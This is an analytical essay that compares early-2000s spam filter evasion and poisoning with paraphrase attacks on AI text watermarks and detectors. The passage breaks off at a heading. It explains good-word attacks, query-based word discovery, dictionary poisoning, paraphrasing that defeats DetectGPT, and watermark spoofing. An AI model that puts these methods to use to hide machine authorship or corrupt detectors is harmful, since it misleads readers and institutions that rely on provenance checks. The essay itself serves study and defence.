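# Spam filters and their evasion as a precedent for paraphrase attacks on AI text watermarks and detectors

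## Detecting unwanted or machine-written text when the writer adapts

Spam filters and AI text detectors both sort text into two classes. A spam filter separates unsolicited advertising and fraud from legitimate mail, and an AI text detector separates human writing from the output of language models such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In both cases, some writers change their text to avoid being flagged. Spammers began doing this in earnest in the early 2000s, when filters that judged email by its words became widely used. Users of language models followed about two decades later, usually by having a second model reword the first one's output. Spam filter evasion has a long enough history to serve as a precedent for evading AI text detectors, provided the two problems are alike in the relevant ways.

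### Scores, thresholds and errors

Spam filters and AI text detectors follow nearly the same basic procedure. *It's starting to look like we'll never come up with a good way…* (Tewari, 2025) describes how a tool analyses a text and produces a score, usually a probability, which a person or institution then acts on, for example by imposing a penalty. The detector flags every text that scores above a threshold and passes the rest. Some filters have two thresholds. SpamBayes, a worked example in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), sorts mail into spam, legitimate and "unsure".

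Two numbers describe how well a detector performs at a given threshold. The false positive rate is the share of innocent texts (legitimate mail, human writing) that it wrongly flags, and the true positive rate is the share of target texts (spam, AI text) that it catches. Raising the threshold lowers both, so a true positive rate means little without the false positive rate. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) tested DetectGPT, which relies on how probable a language model finds a passage. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human texts, DetectGPT caught none of their GPT-3.5 passages. With it set to flag 20%, DetectGPT caught 26.5%. They made most of their comparisons at 1%, and remarked that even this is probably too high for practical use. A 2003 data-mining contest had set the same 1% ceiling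 for spam classifiers, though Fawcett points out in *"In vivo" spam filtering* that its organisers gave no reason for the figure.

A reasoned threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, give the general rule, and a simple case shows how it works. Suppose that correct verdicts cost nothing, and that blocking a legitimate message is c times as bad as letting a spam message through. The filter should then block a message x only when

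P(spam | x) / P(legitimate | x) > c,

which is the same as requiring the probability of spam to exceed c/(c + 1). If a lost message is ten times as bad as a missed spam, the threshold is about 0.91. An early filter by Mehran Sahami and colleagues used 0.999, which amounts to treating one lost message as the equal of 999 spams in the inbox.

Fawcett observes that a missed spam causes slight irritation, while a deleted order or job offer can do serious damage. He adds that users can tolerate such errors far better when the filter moves suspect mail to a folder where they can still find it. A false accusation about authorship is harder to undo than a misfiled email. OpenAI reported that its experimental detector had labelled Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated, and had shown signs of disproportionately affecting students learning English (quoted in Schneier on Security,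 *Detecting AI-Generated Text*, 2023).

Evasion increases the share of a detector's accusations that are false. Suppose a detector with a 1% false positive rate checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by a language model. On text from GPT2-XL, an older model, Krishna and colleagues measured a true positive rate of 70.3% for DetectGPT, which would mean about 70 correct flags and 9 false ones. After automated paraphrasing, the rate fell to 4.6%. If all 100 model-written essays were paraphrased, the detector would catch about 5 of them and still flag the same 9 innocent writers, who would now be most of the people it accused.

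### How the writer responds

Dalvi and colleagues modeled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, and their description of the adversary also fits someone who paraphrases AI text to evade a watermark or detector. The adversary has a message x that the filter flags. Changing x into another message x′ has a cost W(x, x′), and getting past the filter is worth ΔU. The adversary looks for the lowest-cost x′ that scores below the threshold, and makes the change only if W(x, x′) is less than ΔU. In this model, a filter that can be evaded is still effective if the lowest-cost evasion costs more than it is worth to the adversary.

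Disguising a message can also damage it. Spam must still sell something, and Dalvi and colleagues assume that no spammer will alter an email so much that it no longer does. Malware writers face a similar constraint. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, consider it perhaps their greatest difficulty, because changing one instruction can break the program. A paraphrase attack must rewrite AI text to hide its origin while keeping its meaning. Krishna and colleagues checked whether paraphrases kept the meaning with an automatic measure of similarity. They counted a paraphrase as faithful if it scored above 0.76, the average for pairs of human translations of the same passage. Random paragraphs from the same book averaged 0.09.

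These constraints affect spammers and paraphrasers differently. A spammer can pad a message with harmless words and, as Fawcett describes, use formatting to hide them from the recipient, whereas a student has to hand in every sentence. But a spammer also has to keep some of the words that help filters identify spam, such as the product's name, because the recipient needs to recognise them. A paraphraser can often replace the wording that identifies a language model's text with other wording that means much the same.

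An attacker can attack a detector through evasion, which means changing the text to get a different verdict, or through poisoning, which means tampering with the examples the detector learns from. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) separates the two by timing, with poisoning happening during training and evasion after the model is in use. NIST lists early demonstrations of both against spam filters, evasion from 2004 and poisoning from 2008.

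Huang and colleagues describe a poisoning attack on SpamBayes that aims to ruin the filter for everyone's messages, whereas evasion gets the attacker's own message through. The attacker sends the victim emails containing a large part of the dictionary. The filter learns from these emails as examples of spam, so it rates every word in them as slightly more suspect. It then starts to filter out legitimate mail, which uses the same words, until the victim switches it off and sees all the spam. Nearly all the attacks that Huang and colleagues knew real spammers were using in 2011 were evasion.

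Poisoning matters here mainly because it can undermine retraining, the obvious remedy for evasion. A static classifier is a detector that does not change after attackers begin to adapt to it. An adaptive defence combines a detector with a procedure that changes the detector, or the evidence it uses, in response to attacks. The simplest such procedure is retraining on fresh examples, which an attacker can corrupt if they can slip examples into the training data. A static classifier cannot be poisoned once it is in service, but it remains exposed to all other attacks.

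Detectors also become less accurate when nobody is attacking them. Fawcett recounts that a flood of spam in April 2003 advertised playing cards with the faces of "Iraq's Most Wanted". The campaign soon faded, and its distinctive words lost most of their value for identifying spam. Ordinary retraining can keep up with this kind of drift. Dalvi and colleagues insist that adversaries are a separate problem, because they change their text in response to the classifier and will change it again when the classifier changes. AI text detectors face both problems. New language models come out every few months with their own writing patterns, and people edit those models' output to get past current detectors.

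### Three ways to test whether a model wrote a text

A watermark is a pattern, invisible to readers, that the provider of a language model puts into the model's choice of tokens (words or parts of words). A secret number, called the key, determines the pattern, and a detector with the same key can measure how closely a text follows it. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, the system that Google uses in Gemini. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026), Anthropic announced in August 2026 that all new Claude models would carry a watermark based on the same approach. A positive result is evidence that one provider's model produced the text, but a negative result does not show whether another company's model did.

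A provenance classifier needs no preparation by the AI provider. Its makers train a model on human and AI texts to tell them apart by style, then apply it to any text. Dathathri and colleagues object that such classifiers do poorly on kinds of text they were not trained on, and that they depend on a difference between human and machine writing that may shrink as models improve. *Beyond Detection* (2026) treats zero-shot tests, such as DetectGPT, as a separate family. These tests skip the training and use the probabilities a language model assigns to the text. They also need no key and judge by wording, but they require a suitable model to run the text through.

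In retrieval detection, the provider stores everything its model writes and checks a suspect text against that record. Krishna and colleagues proposed this as a defense against paraphrasing. They match texts by meaning, so a reworded copy can still be traced to the original. The method requires a permanent archive of what users asked a model to write, which Dathathri and colleagues identify as a privacy problem.

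| Test | What the tester looks for | Secret key | Provider's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | The key's pattern in the choice of tokens | Needed | Needed |
| Provenance classifier | A style like that of known AI text | Not needed | Not needed |
| Retrieval detection | A stored output with the same meaning | Not needed | Needed |

How much an evader can find out also depends on who holds the key or the record. NIST reports that attackers who can only submit inputs and see the verdicts often succeed in fewer than 1,000 tries. Anyone can do this with a public provenance classifier, and Tewari sees no way to prevent it, because a detector has to be available to be useful. Watermarks are harder to test for now. Nemecek and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that no public tool could test the deployed systems, so someone who paraphrases Claude's output cannot check whether the watermark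 is gone. Anthropic has promised a public detection service, which would let both honest users and evaders check.

Poisoning is less effective against watermarks, because a detector that only measures a fixed pattern does not change in response to the texts it examines. An attacker can instead try spoofing, which means giving a text a watermark it should not have so that readers attribute it to the wrong source.

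### The precedent as an argument

People who write about AI text detection often call it an "arms race" but rarely compare it to spam. Tewari does call training a provenance classifier "similar in spirit to spam filtering", but he means that both are built from labelled examples, and he does not discuss how spam filters fared. In Penn Engineering's *Detecting Machine-Generated Text*, the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch says that detection and evasion advance together. The security writer Bruce Schneier did not expect detectors to win when he took up the subject in 2023. In a later essay, Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026), he and Nathan Sanders doubt that any editor or technology can keep telling human from machine writing. Neither piece uses email spam as a precedent. *DACTYL* (2025), which introduces a collection of AI texts for testing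 detectors, draws a more hopeful lesson from the long contest over automated accounts on social media. It argues that developers should give up on the one-time detector and keep looking for their classifier's weaknesses after release.

The spam precedent, then, is an argument that one has to assemble. It rests on three premises:

1. Spammers quickly evaded filters that judged email by its words.
2. Watermarks and provenance classifiers also rest on wording.
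3. A detector that rests on wording fails once writers adapt to it, unless it adapts too.

If all three hold, watermarks and provenance classifiers will fail unless they become part of an adaptive defence. The argument doesn't apply to retrieval detection, at least when it matches texts by meaning.

The first premise has good but limited support from writing of the time. Dalvi and colleagues wrote in 2004 that word-based filters had been quite successful at first and that spammers soon learned to fool them. They also wrote that filter makers then caught up with the new tricks and spammers moved on to others, so in their account evasion did not simply win. How much a filter lost in each round, and how much it regained by retraining, has to be measured.

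The second premise is true of both kinds of detector, but in different senses. A provenance classifier closely resembles a spam filter in that it learns from examples which features go with which class of text, and an attacker can train a similar one independently. A watermark detector looks for a pattern that the provider deliberately put in the text and that nobody can read without the key. Spam filters that judged mail by its vocabulary had no comparable secret. This secrecy may not help much against an attacker who rewrites everything, since a person can replace the marked words without knowing which ones they are.

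The main difficulty with the third premise is that "adapts" can mean different things. It can mean retraining the same detector on the attackers' latest texts, which helps only if rewriting leaves some trace in the wording to learn from. It can also mean using evidence that the writer cannot change by choosing other words, such as the server an email came from or a provider's record of what its model wrote.

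## Bayesian spam filters, 1998–2003

A Bayesian spam filter learns how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and uses these frequencies to estimate the probability that a new message is spam. Researchers published the first such filters in 1998, to little effect. They became popular after *A Plan for Spam*, by the programmer Paul Graham (2002), described a version that was simple to build. Blosser and Josephsen (2004), in *Scalable Centralized Bayesian Spam Mitigation with Bogofilter*, recall that many people hailed the approach as a possible permanent solution, and that hobbyists and companies produced implementations almost immediately.

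### Keyword rules and blocklists

Most earlier filters looked for hand-picked keywords. Microsoft Outlook 2000 came with 58 patterns, one of which flagged any message whose body contained ",000", "!!" and "$". MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) describes two problems with this approach. Words such as "unsubscribe" also occur in legitimate mail, and spammers soon switched to spellings such as "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe". Graham spent about six months writing rules before he tried statistics. Checking for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false positives. But the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and each stricter rule flagged more legitimate mail.

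Blocklists rejected mail from servers with a bad reputation, whatever the message said. A group called MAPS started the best-known list in 1997. *The Destiny of Blacklists* (Graham, 2005) reports that MAPS later listed servers it knew were not sending spam, to put pressure on their owners, and so blocked mail from everyone else who used those servers. David Nelson of Giga Information Group found that the MAPS list caught only 24% of spam, with 34% false positives, according to jmason.ie's *MAPS gets the TCR treatment, a public corpus, and a wedding* (2002).

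### The first learned filters

In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), Sahami, Dumais and colleagues also objected that hand-written rules give only a yes or a no. A filter needs a probability to weigh the risk of losing a legitimate message against the risk of letting spam through. Their program learned to estimate this probability from mail that people had already sorted. It used the 500 features that best separated junk from legitimate mail, and blocked a message only if the probability that it was junk exceeded 99.9%.

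They tested it on 1,789 messages, 1,578 of them junk and 211 legitimate. The program learned from the first 1,538 and classified the 251 that arrived later. Using words alone, it caught 94.3% of the junk and misfiled 6.6% of the legitimate mail. They then added about 35 hand-picked phrases and about 20 features unrelated to wording, such as the sender's domain type and the hour the message arrived. With these, the program caught 98.3% of the junk and misfiled no legitimate mail. The published percentages imply that the test contained only 76 legitimate messages, so the number misfiled fell from five to none. Most of that improvement came from the features unrelated to wording, since the phrases alone prevented only one of the five errors.

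A second trial was closer to ordinary use. The program learned from 2,593 messages, a year of one person's mail, and then sorted the following week's. It caught 36 of 45 junk messages (80%) and marked 3 of 177 legitimate ones (1.7%) as junk. One was junk that somebody had forwarded with the comment "Check out this spam...", and the other two were unimportant news stories. Sahami and colleagues concluded that the method was ready for commercial use.

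Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, checked this on 481 spam and 618 legitimate messages, using words only. With a threshold of 90%, their best learned filter caught 75.9% of the spam and misfiled about 6 legitimate messages, while Outlook's 58 patterns caught 53.0% and misfiled about 13. The learned filter was still not safe enough to delete mail unseen. Even at Sahami and colleagues' 99.9% threshold, it misfiled a few legitimate messages, and given the weight that threshold puts on a lost message, users were better off with no filter. Androutsopoulos and colleagues recommended a safety net, such as returning a blocked message to its sender with instructions for reaching the recipient at a private address.

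### Graham's method, step by step

Graham began with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, all from his own mail. His program split each whole message into words, including its headers (the lines that record the sender and route) and formatting code. A "word" could therefore be a server's name or "ff0000", the code for bright red, which was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term.

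The program then counted how often each word occurred in each collection. If a word occurs b times in B spam messages and g times in G legitimate ones, its spam probability is

p = (b/B) / (b/B + g/G).

In a later article, Graham (2002) gives the example of "cash", which occurs in 200 of 1,000 spams and 3 of 500 legitimate emails. Its spam probability is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.006), or about 0.971. The filter in *A Plan for Spam* also doubled every legitimate count to reduce false positives, which would lower this figure to about 0.943. Words found in only one of the collections received 0.99 or 0.01, and words found in neither received 0.4. Graham chose these values by trial and error.

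For a new message, the filter selected the fifteen words whose probabilities lay furthest from 0.5 in either direction and ignored the rest. It combined the fifteen with the formula

P = Πp / (Πp + Π(1 − p)),

where Π means "multiply together the values for all the selected words". If P exceeded 0.9, the message was spam. The exact threshold hardly mattered, because few messages scored anywhere near the middle.

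Graham works through an example with two words. In his mail, "sexy" had a spam probability of 0.99 and "sex" 0.97. The products are 0.99 × 0.97 = 0.9603 and 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003, so the combined probability is 0.9603 / (0.9603 + 0.0003), or about 0.9997. The calculation is easier to follow in odds. The two probabilities are equivalent to odds of 99 to 1 and about 32 to 1, which multiply to give odds of about 3,200 to 1 that the message is spam.

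Innocent words lower the odds that a message is spam in the same way. A word with a probability of 0.01 divides the odds by 99. Adding one such word to the example leaves P at 0.97, still above the threshold, but adding a second lowers it to about 0.25. Graham shows a real spam offering web hosting that got through this way because it happened to contain "perl", "python", "tcl", "scripting" and "morris". Graham was a programmer with a friend called Morris, so his filter gave each of these words a probability of 0.01.

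The formula rests on two assumptions, both stated in *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003). The first is that words occur independently of each other within spam and within legitimate mail, which is why statisticians call the method "naive". This is false, because emails that contain "sexy" are more likely than others to contain "sex". The second word therefore adds less evidence than the formula assumes, and the resulting probability is too extreme. The second assumption is that, before the filter considers its words, a message is as likely to be spam as not. Graham made this assumption because the proportion of spam in his mail changed from hour to hour. It matters less when the words are strong evidence. In the week that Sahami and colleagues tested, about one message in five was junk. Using that proportion would cut the odds in the example from 3,200 to 1 to about 800 to 1, and P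 would still be above 0.998.

### Error rates in Graham's own mail

In August 2002 Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000, with no false positives. In January 2003 he reported results for an improved version, which preserved capital letters and recorded where in the message each word appeared. "Free" now had a spam probability of 0.98 in a subject line, against 0.65 in the body. Between 10 December 2002 and 10 January 2003 he received about 1,750 spams, of which 4 reached his inbox, so the filter caught about 99.75%. Since he began, it had misfiled five of about 7,740 legitimate emails, a rate of 0.06%. Three of those errors came in the last month. Two were company newsletters, and the third was a message from Egypt written entirely in capitals, which resembled a Nigerian fraud now that the filter distinguished capital letters.

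He thought the 0.06% was unreliable because it was based on so few errors. The figures also describe the mail of one programmer, whose legitimate correspondence was full of words that spammers rarely used.

Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin's filter, also published in 1998, did much worse than Graham's, catching 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives. They had trained it on just 160 spam and 466 legitimate messages, but Graham thought the most important reason was probably that they had ignored the headers. His explanation fits what Sahami and colleagues found when they added features unrelated to wording. But the *Background Reading* for SpamBayes, a free filter based on Graham's essay, reports very good results from message bodies alone and from headers alone, and the best results from using both.

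### Robinson's refinement and the "unsure" verdict

Tim Peters and other developers of the Python programming language started SpamBayes within weeks of Graham's essay. They soon found that the messages Graham's formula misclassified usually had extreme scores. Some legitimate messages scored close to 1 and some spam close to 0, so moving the threshold could not correct these errors.

Gary Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, proposed two changes. The first concerns rare words. If a word has occurred in one email and that email was spam, its raw probability is 1, which is far too confident. Robinson pulls such values towards a starting guess:

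f = (s·x + n·p) / (s + n).

Here n is the number of emails that contained the word, x is the score assumed for a word that has not appeared in any email, and s is the weight given to that assumption. With his suggested values of x = 0.5 and s = 1, a word that has appeared in only one email, which was spam, scores 0.75. As more emails containing the word arrive, f approaches p.

The second change replaces Graham's combining formula with a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher devised for pooling the results of separate tests. Suppose that the n word scores in a message were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then −2 times the natural logarithm of their product would follow a known distribution, chi-square with 2n degrees of freedom. One can therefore calculate how often chance alone would produce a product as small as the one observed. Robinson does this twice:

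H = Pr(χ² ≥ −2 ln Πf)

S = Pr(χ² ≥ −2 ln Π(1 − f))

I = (1 + H − S) / 2

Many innocent words make H very small, and many incriminating words make S very small. The final score I is near 1 for spam and near 0 for legitimate mail. In the two-word example, H is about 0.999 and S about 0.003, so I is about 0.998 and the message is classified as spam, as it was under Graham's method.

The methods differ when the evidence is mixed. Suppose eight of a message's fifteen selected words score 0.99 and seven score 0.01. In Graham's formula, seven pairs cancel out, leaving one word at 0.99, so P is 0.99. If that word had scored 0.01 instead, P would have been 0.01. In Robinson's method, H and S are both tiny, because chance would almost never produce so many extreme scores of either kind, and I comes out at 0.50. Robinson's example of such a message is a spam that a friend forwards in order to talk about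 it, much like the email that the 1998 filter had misfiled.

SpamBayes labels this middle range "unsure", which by default covers scores between 0.2 and 0.9. *spamprob combining* (Peters, 2002) reports that the new method made 14 errors on 20,000 legitimate and 14,000 spam messages. Nine of those errors were among the only 26 messages that scored between 0.50 and 0.80, so someone could have found most of the mistakes by checking fewer than one message in a thousand. Graham's formula made more errors on the same mail, all with scores of almost exactly 0 or 1.

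That was an easy test, since the legitimate mail came from a discussion group about Python and the spam from somewhere else. The 2005 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) provided a harder one, with 39,399 legitimate and 52,790 spam messages. Its rules required a yes or no for each message, so Meyer (2005), in *A TREC along the Spam Track with SpamBayes*, replaced the unsure range with a single threshold of 0.6. TREC reported that SpamBayes, with its other settings at their defaults, misfiled 0.26% of the legitimate mail and missed 4.10% of the spam. Meyer writes that in normal use, SpamBayes marks 1 to 5% of messages as unsure. Users have to correct more messages by hand than with a two-way filter, but they have far fewer to check for errors.

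### What the designers expected of spammers

Sahami and colleagues expected junk mail to change over time and wanted filters that could keep up, but they did not consider a sender who studied the filter. Graham held that anyone proposing a filter must say how well spammers could get past it if they knew exactly how it worked.

Graham thought spammers could evade the filter by using fewer incriminating words or more innocent ones. Odd spellings would not help for long, because a filter that kept learning would soon treat "c0ck" as stronger evidence of spam than the ordinary spelling. Padding a message with random words would also fail, because the filter used only the fifteen most telling words, and neutral words would not be among them. Spammers would need words that were especially common in the recipient's own legitimate mail, such as friends' names or job vocabulary, and Graham thought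 they had no way to find out what those were. Good-word attacks later tested this assumption.

Graham predicted that the spam of the future would consist of a few bland words and a link, and by January 2003 he had received one, whose sender claimed to have just finished a homepage. He doubted that such messages would be profitable, because even ordinary spam might get only 15 replies per million and a vaguer pitch should get fewer. Dalvi and colleagues later included the same tradeoff between cost and gain in their model. Graham also noted that some products would be harder to disguise than others. It is hard to sell a mortgage without writing "mortgage" or "rate", while an advertisement for a dating site can pass for a personal email. For messages like that, he expected filters to depend eventually on the link and the headers.

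Others worried more that spammers would disguise their messages. At a conference at MIT in January 2003, John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the filter POPFile, showed how formatting code could make a message readable on screen but gibberish to most filters. According to ;login:'s *2003 MIT Spam Conference* (2003), the lesson was that a filter must work on the text as the recipient sees it. Paul Graham considered such tricks a finite set of loopholes that programmers could close one at a time.

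Paul Graham had the most hope for filters trained on each user's own mail. A spammer can install a copy of a shared filter and adjust a message until it passes, and the company Assurance Systems was already checking customers' mailings against the popular filter SpamAssassin. If everyone's filter were different, the spammer would have to test each change by sending out a mailing.

Graham's plan depended on users sorting their mail, and he suspected that the few people who replied to spam were also the least likely to bother. He therefore urged AOL and Microsoft to supply filters already trained on mail from all their users. Each filter would then adapt to its user as that person deleted messages. Until the filters adapted, each provider's users would all have the same one, and a spammer could test messages on a copy.

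## How spammers evaded word-based filters, and what retraining recovered, 2003–2010

By the summer of 2003, spammers were writing messages specifically to get past Bayesian filters, adding innocent words and using fewer incriminating ones. Graham had foreseen both approaches. In *So Far, So Good* (2003), he reported that the spammers' tricks were not working, since his filter still caught over 99.7% of his spam.

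### Misspellings, added words and images

A misspelled word that the filter has never seen has no recorded spam probability, so Graham's filter gave it 0.4, close to neutral. The message containing "sexy" (0.99) and "sex" (0.97) scored 0.9997. If the spammer respells both words in ways that are new to the filter, the score falls to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36), or about 0.31, and the message passes. But legitimate mail almost never contains such spellings. Once the filter has learned from enough spam that does, each spelling gets a probability of 0.99 and the message scores 0.9999, slightly higher than before the disguise. In Graham's mail, "Viagra" had a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" 0.9998. The odds of spam were therefore about 77 times as high for the misspelling, though he noted that the gap would be smaller for people who did not write about spam.

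Spammers also broke up words with spaces, or with formatting code that did not show on the recipient's screen. This interfered with how the filter split a message into words before scoring them. The fragments soon became signs of spam too, and a lone "S" in a subject line scored 0.9427 in Graham's filter. Retraining was only a partial answer, because it updated the word counts but not the splitting method, which programmers had to revise by hand. Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, complained that machine learning had declined into "a cat and mouse game", and described a filter that would also learn how best to split up mail.

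In the good-word attack, the spammer adds innocent words to influence the filter's last step, which combines the evidence. Suppose the spammer adds five words, each with a spam probability of 0.2, to the two-word message. Each word divides the odds that the message is spam by 4, so together they divide the odds by 1,024. The odds fall from about 3,200 to 1 to about 3 to 1, P falls to about 0.76, and the message passes.

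A word might score 0.2 because it occurs in 4% of legitimate messages and 1% of spam. If spammers add it to their messages until it also occurs in 4% of spam, a retrained filter will score it at 0.5. Five such words leave the odds unchanged, so P returns to 0.9997 and the filter catches the message again. If spammers keep adding the word until it occurs in 16% of spam, it will score 0.8 and count against any message that contains it, including legitimate ones.

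Few spammers chose their words this well in 2003. Most inserted random dictionary words or pasted in passages from books and news articles. As Graham had expected, the random words were mostly neutral. The pasted passages resembled neither spam nor his usual email. Random sender names helped the filter, since none of his real correspondents was named Krystal or Louella.

Putting the text in an image leaves the filter with almost no words to look up. Graham thought the remaining clues were enough, because the code that displays an image and the web address it loads from both had very high spam probabilities. These clues became less reliable as image spam developed. By 2006, a year the security company Kaspersky singled out for the use of graphics in spam, spammers had begun to embed the image in the message itself, surround it with harmless text and vary each copy slightly so that filters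 could not match it to known spam. Mail servers had too little computing power to read the text in every image. Retraining on words could do little against messages whose words were unrelated to what they sold, and providers came to rely more on evidence about the sender, such as authentication and reputation.

Graham thought spammers were likely to succeed only by rewriting their sales pitches in less typical language. Programs could insert or misspell words, but they could not rewrite a message. "It would take AI to do that," he wrote. Each spammer would also need euphemisms that earlier spammers had not used up.

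### Guessing which words are innocent

Researchers began measuring good-word attacks in 2004. At that year's MIT Spam Conference, John Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on his own filter, POPFile. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message without getting any feedback. The filter let through only 0.04% of the altered messages (Graham-Cumming, 2006, *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*).

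In the second attack, each message contained a web bug, an image that loads from the sender's server when someone opens the email. The sender could therefore tell which messages had arrived, and trained a second Bayesian filter to recognise which added words helped. After 10,000 messages to a single user, this produced a small set of words that would get spam past that user's filter. *spam classification breaker*, a post on a python.org mailing list, points out that words such as "Berkshire" and "Marriott" seemed innocent only to Graham-Cumming's filter, perhaps because he had attended a conference there, so they would have been little use against anyone else. Email programs could stop the attack by not loading remote images.

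The same post describes an easier trick, which its author had seen on rare occasions. The spammer replies to a message the victim sent to a public mailing list and quotes all of it, because it almost certainly contains words that the victim's filter scores as innocent. Even this takes far more effort than sending one message to millions of addresses.

Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tested two filters in 2004. They trained SpamBayes on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages from public collections. They also trained CRM114, which uses sequences of words as well as single ones. They then added words to a very short advertisement for anti-spyware software, making 1,000 versions for each number of words added. CRM114 caught every version. With 50 common English words added, SpamBayes classified 984 of the 1,000 versions as unsure and the rest as spam. With 100, it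 classified 943 as legitimate. Random dictionary words were much less effective, and with 100 of them added, SpamBayes classified no version as legitimate.

Wittel and Wu then added the original advertisement to SpamBayes's training mail, which reduced the count from 943 to 735. This is little evidence about retraining in general, because they did not train the filter on any of the padded versions.

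Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, repeated the experiment for the SpamBayes developers. Trained on public mail, his filter did worse when 50 common words were added to the advertisement, passing 319 of 1,000 versions as legitimate. Trained on his own mail, it often answered "unsure" but passed none in 21,000 trials covering three training procedures and up to 400 added words. The public mail had made the test easy for the attacker because, after training on it, SpamBayes scored the advertisement only 0.93 even without added words, just above the spam threshold of 0.9. After training on Meyer's mail, the score was 0.998. His results come from one mailbox and one advertisement, but they support Graham's argument that personal filters are harder to beat.

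### Finding innocent words by querying the filter

Many people, however, shared a filter with their email provider's other users. Lowd and Meek studied this case in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and tested them on 10,000 messages from the first week of May 2004. One was a naive Bayes filter, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which also gives each word a weight but adjusts all the weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail. They set both to a false positive rate of 10%, which they justified partly by errors in the users' labels. The filters were more vulnerable at 5%.

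Lowd and Meek estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so many spammers already used them. Without feedback, the best method was to choose words common in news articles or newsgroup posts but rare in spam. With the best source of text, getting half of the blocked spam through took 112 words for the naive Bayes filter and 149 for the maximum entropy filter. But an attacker without feedback could not know which source to use, and the best source for one filter was the worst for the other. Choosing the wrong source raised the numbers to 257 and 735, respectively.

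An attacker who can send test messages and see the verdicts has a more reliable method. The attacker starts with a legitimate message and turns it into spam one word at a time, stopping when the filter only just classifies it as spam. The attacker then tests dictionary words by adding each one alone to that message, and any word that changes the verdict back to legitimate is a good word. With more test messages, the attacker can compare the good words and keep the strongest.

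| How the attacker chose the words | Words needed against naive Bayes (queries) | Words needed against maximum entropy (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess without feedback | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words found | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

When nobody was attacking, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter, but it was easier to beat with test messages because it gave some innocent words very large weights. How many test messages are worth sending depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek suggest that 100,000 would be reasonable for getting 10 million emails past a filter, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects 1,000 accounts.

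### What retraining recovered

Lowd and Meek tried several defences and found only frequent retraining effective. To test retraining, they took lists of 1,000 good words and added words from them to each spam message, one at a time, until it passed the filter or had 100 extra words. Against the original naive Bayes filter, the list of the first good words found cut the amount of spam blocked by 62.5%, and the list of the strongest cut it by 87.2%. Against the maximum entropy filter, both lists cut it by more than 99%.

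They then added 5,000 messages to the training mail, altering the spam among them in the same way, and tested the filters on another 5,000. Both retrained filters blocked almost exactly as much altered spam as they had blocked before any attack. The largest remaining loss was 0.15%, and the naive Bayes filter blocked 1.4% more than before against the strongest words.

This recovery is impressive, but the conditions favoured the defender. The attackers kept using their old word lists, although a few thousand queries might have given them new ones. Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. Lowd and Meek also weighted the new messages by copying them up to 100 times, and chose the number of copies that worked best on the test mail. The experiment shows that retraining can cancel out a particular list of words, but not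 who would win if both sides kept adapting.

A good-word attack also leaves plenty of evidence for retraining, because the original spam stays in place. The filter only had to stop counting the added words as signs of legitimate mail, and it could then identify the spam by its sales pitch.

### Poisoning the training mail

A filter that keeps retraining will learn from mail that attackers have written. Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) exploited this in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* by adding common English words to spam that a filter learned from. According to Graham-Cumming's review, precision (the share of flagged messages that are spam) fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another, because the filter began flagging more legitimate mail.

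Graham-Cumming tried to make a filter too lenient. He sent it spam messages whose body was a single random eight-letter word, and the filter automatically learned from each one. The flood of new words lowered the spam probability of every other word. He needed 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered, and he called the attack impractical.

The dictionary attack on SpamBayes was far more efficient. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested it on a filter trained on 10,000 messages. Adding 101 attack emails, about 1% of the training mail, made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate messages. Each attack email contained 90,000 words common in newsgroup posts. When attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail.

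Nelson and colleagues also described an attack aimed at a single expected email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words that the bid is likely to use, so that the filter learns to associate them with spam. With 300 attack emails, guessing 30% of the target's words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the 20 emails tested.

One defence was to check each message before learning from it. The filter trained on a small sample of mail with and without the new message, and rejected the message if it caused too many extra errors. This caught every dictionary-attack email and rejected none of 120 ordinary spams. It failed against the attack on a single expected email, because the harm did not show until that email arrived.

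Spammers do not seem to have adopted these methods. In *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) compared the dictionary attack with the one he had published with Stern and Shepherd four years earlier, and said he had not seen spammers using it.

### Models of the contest

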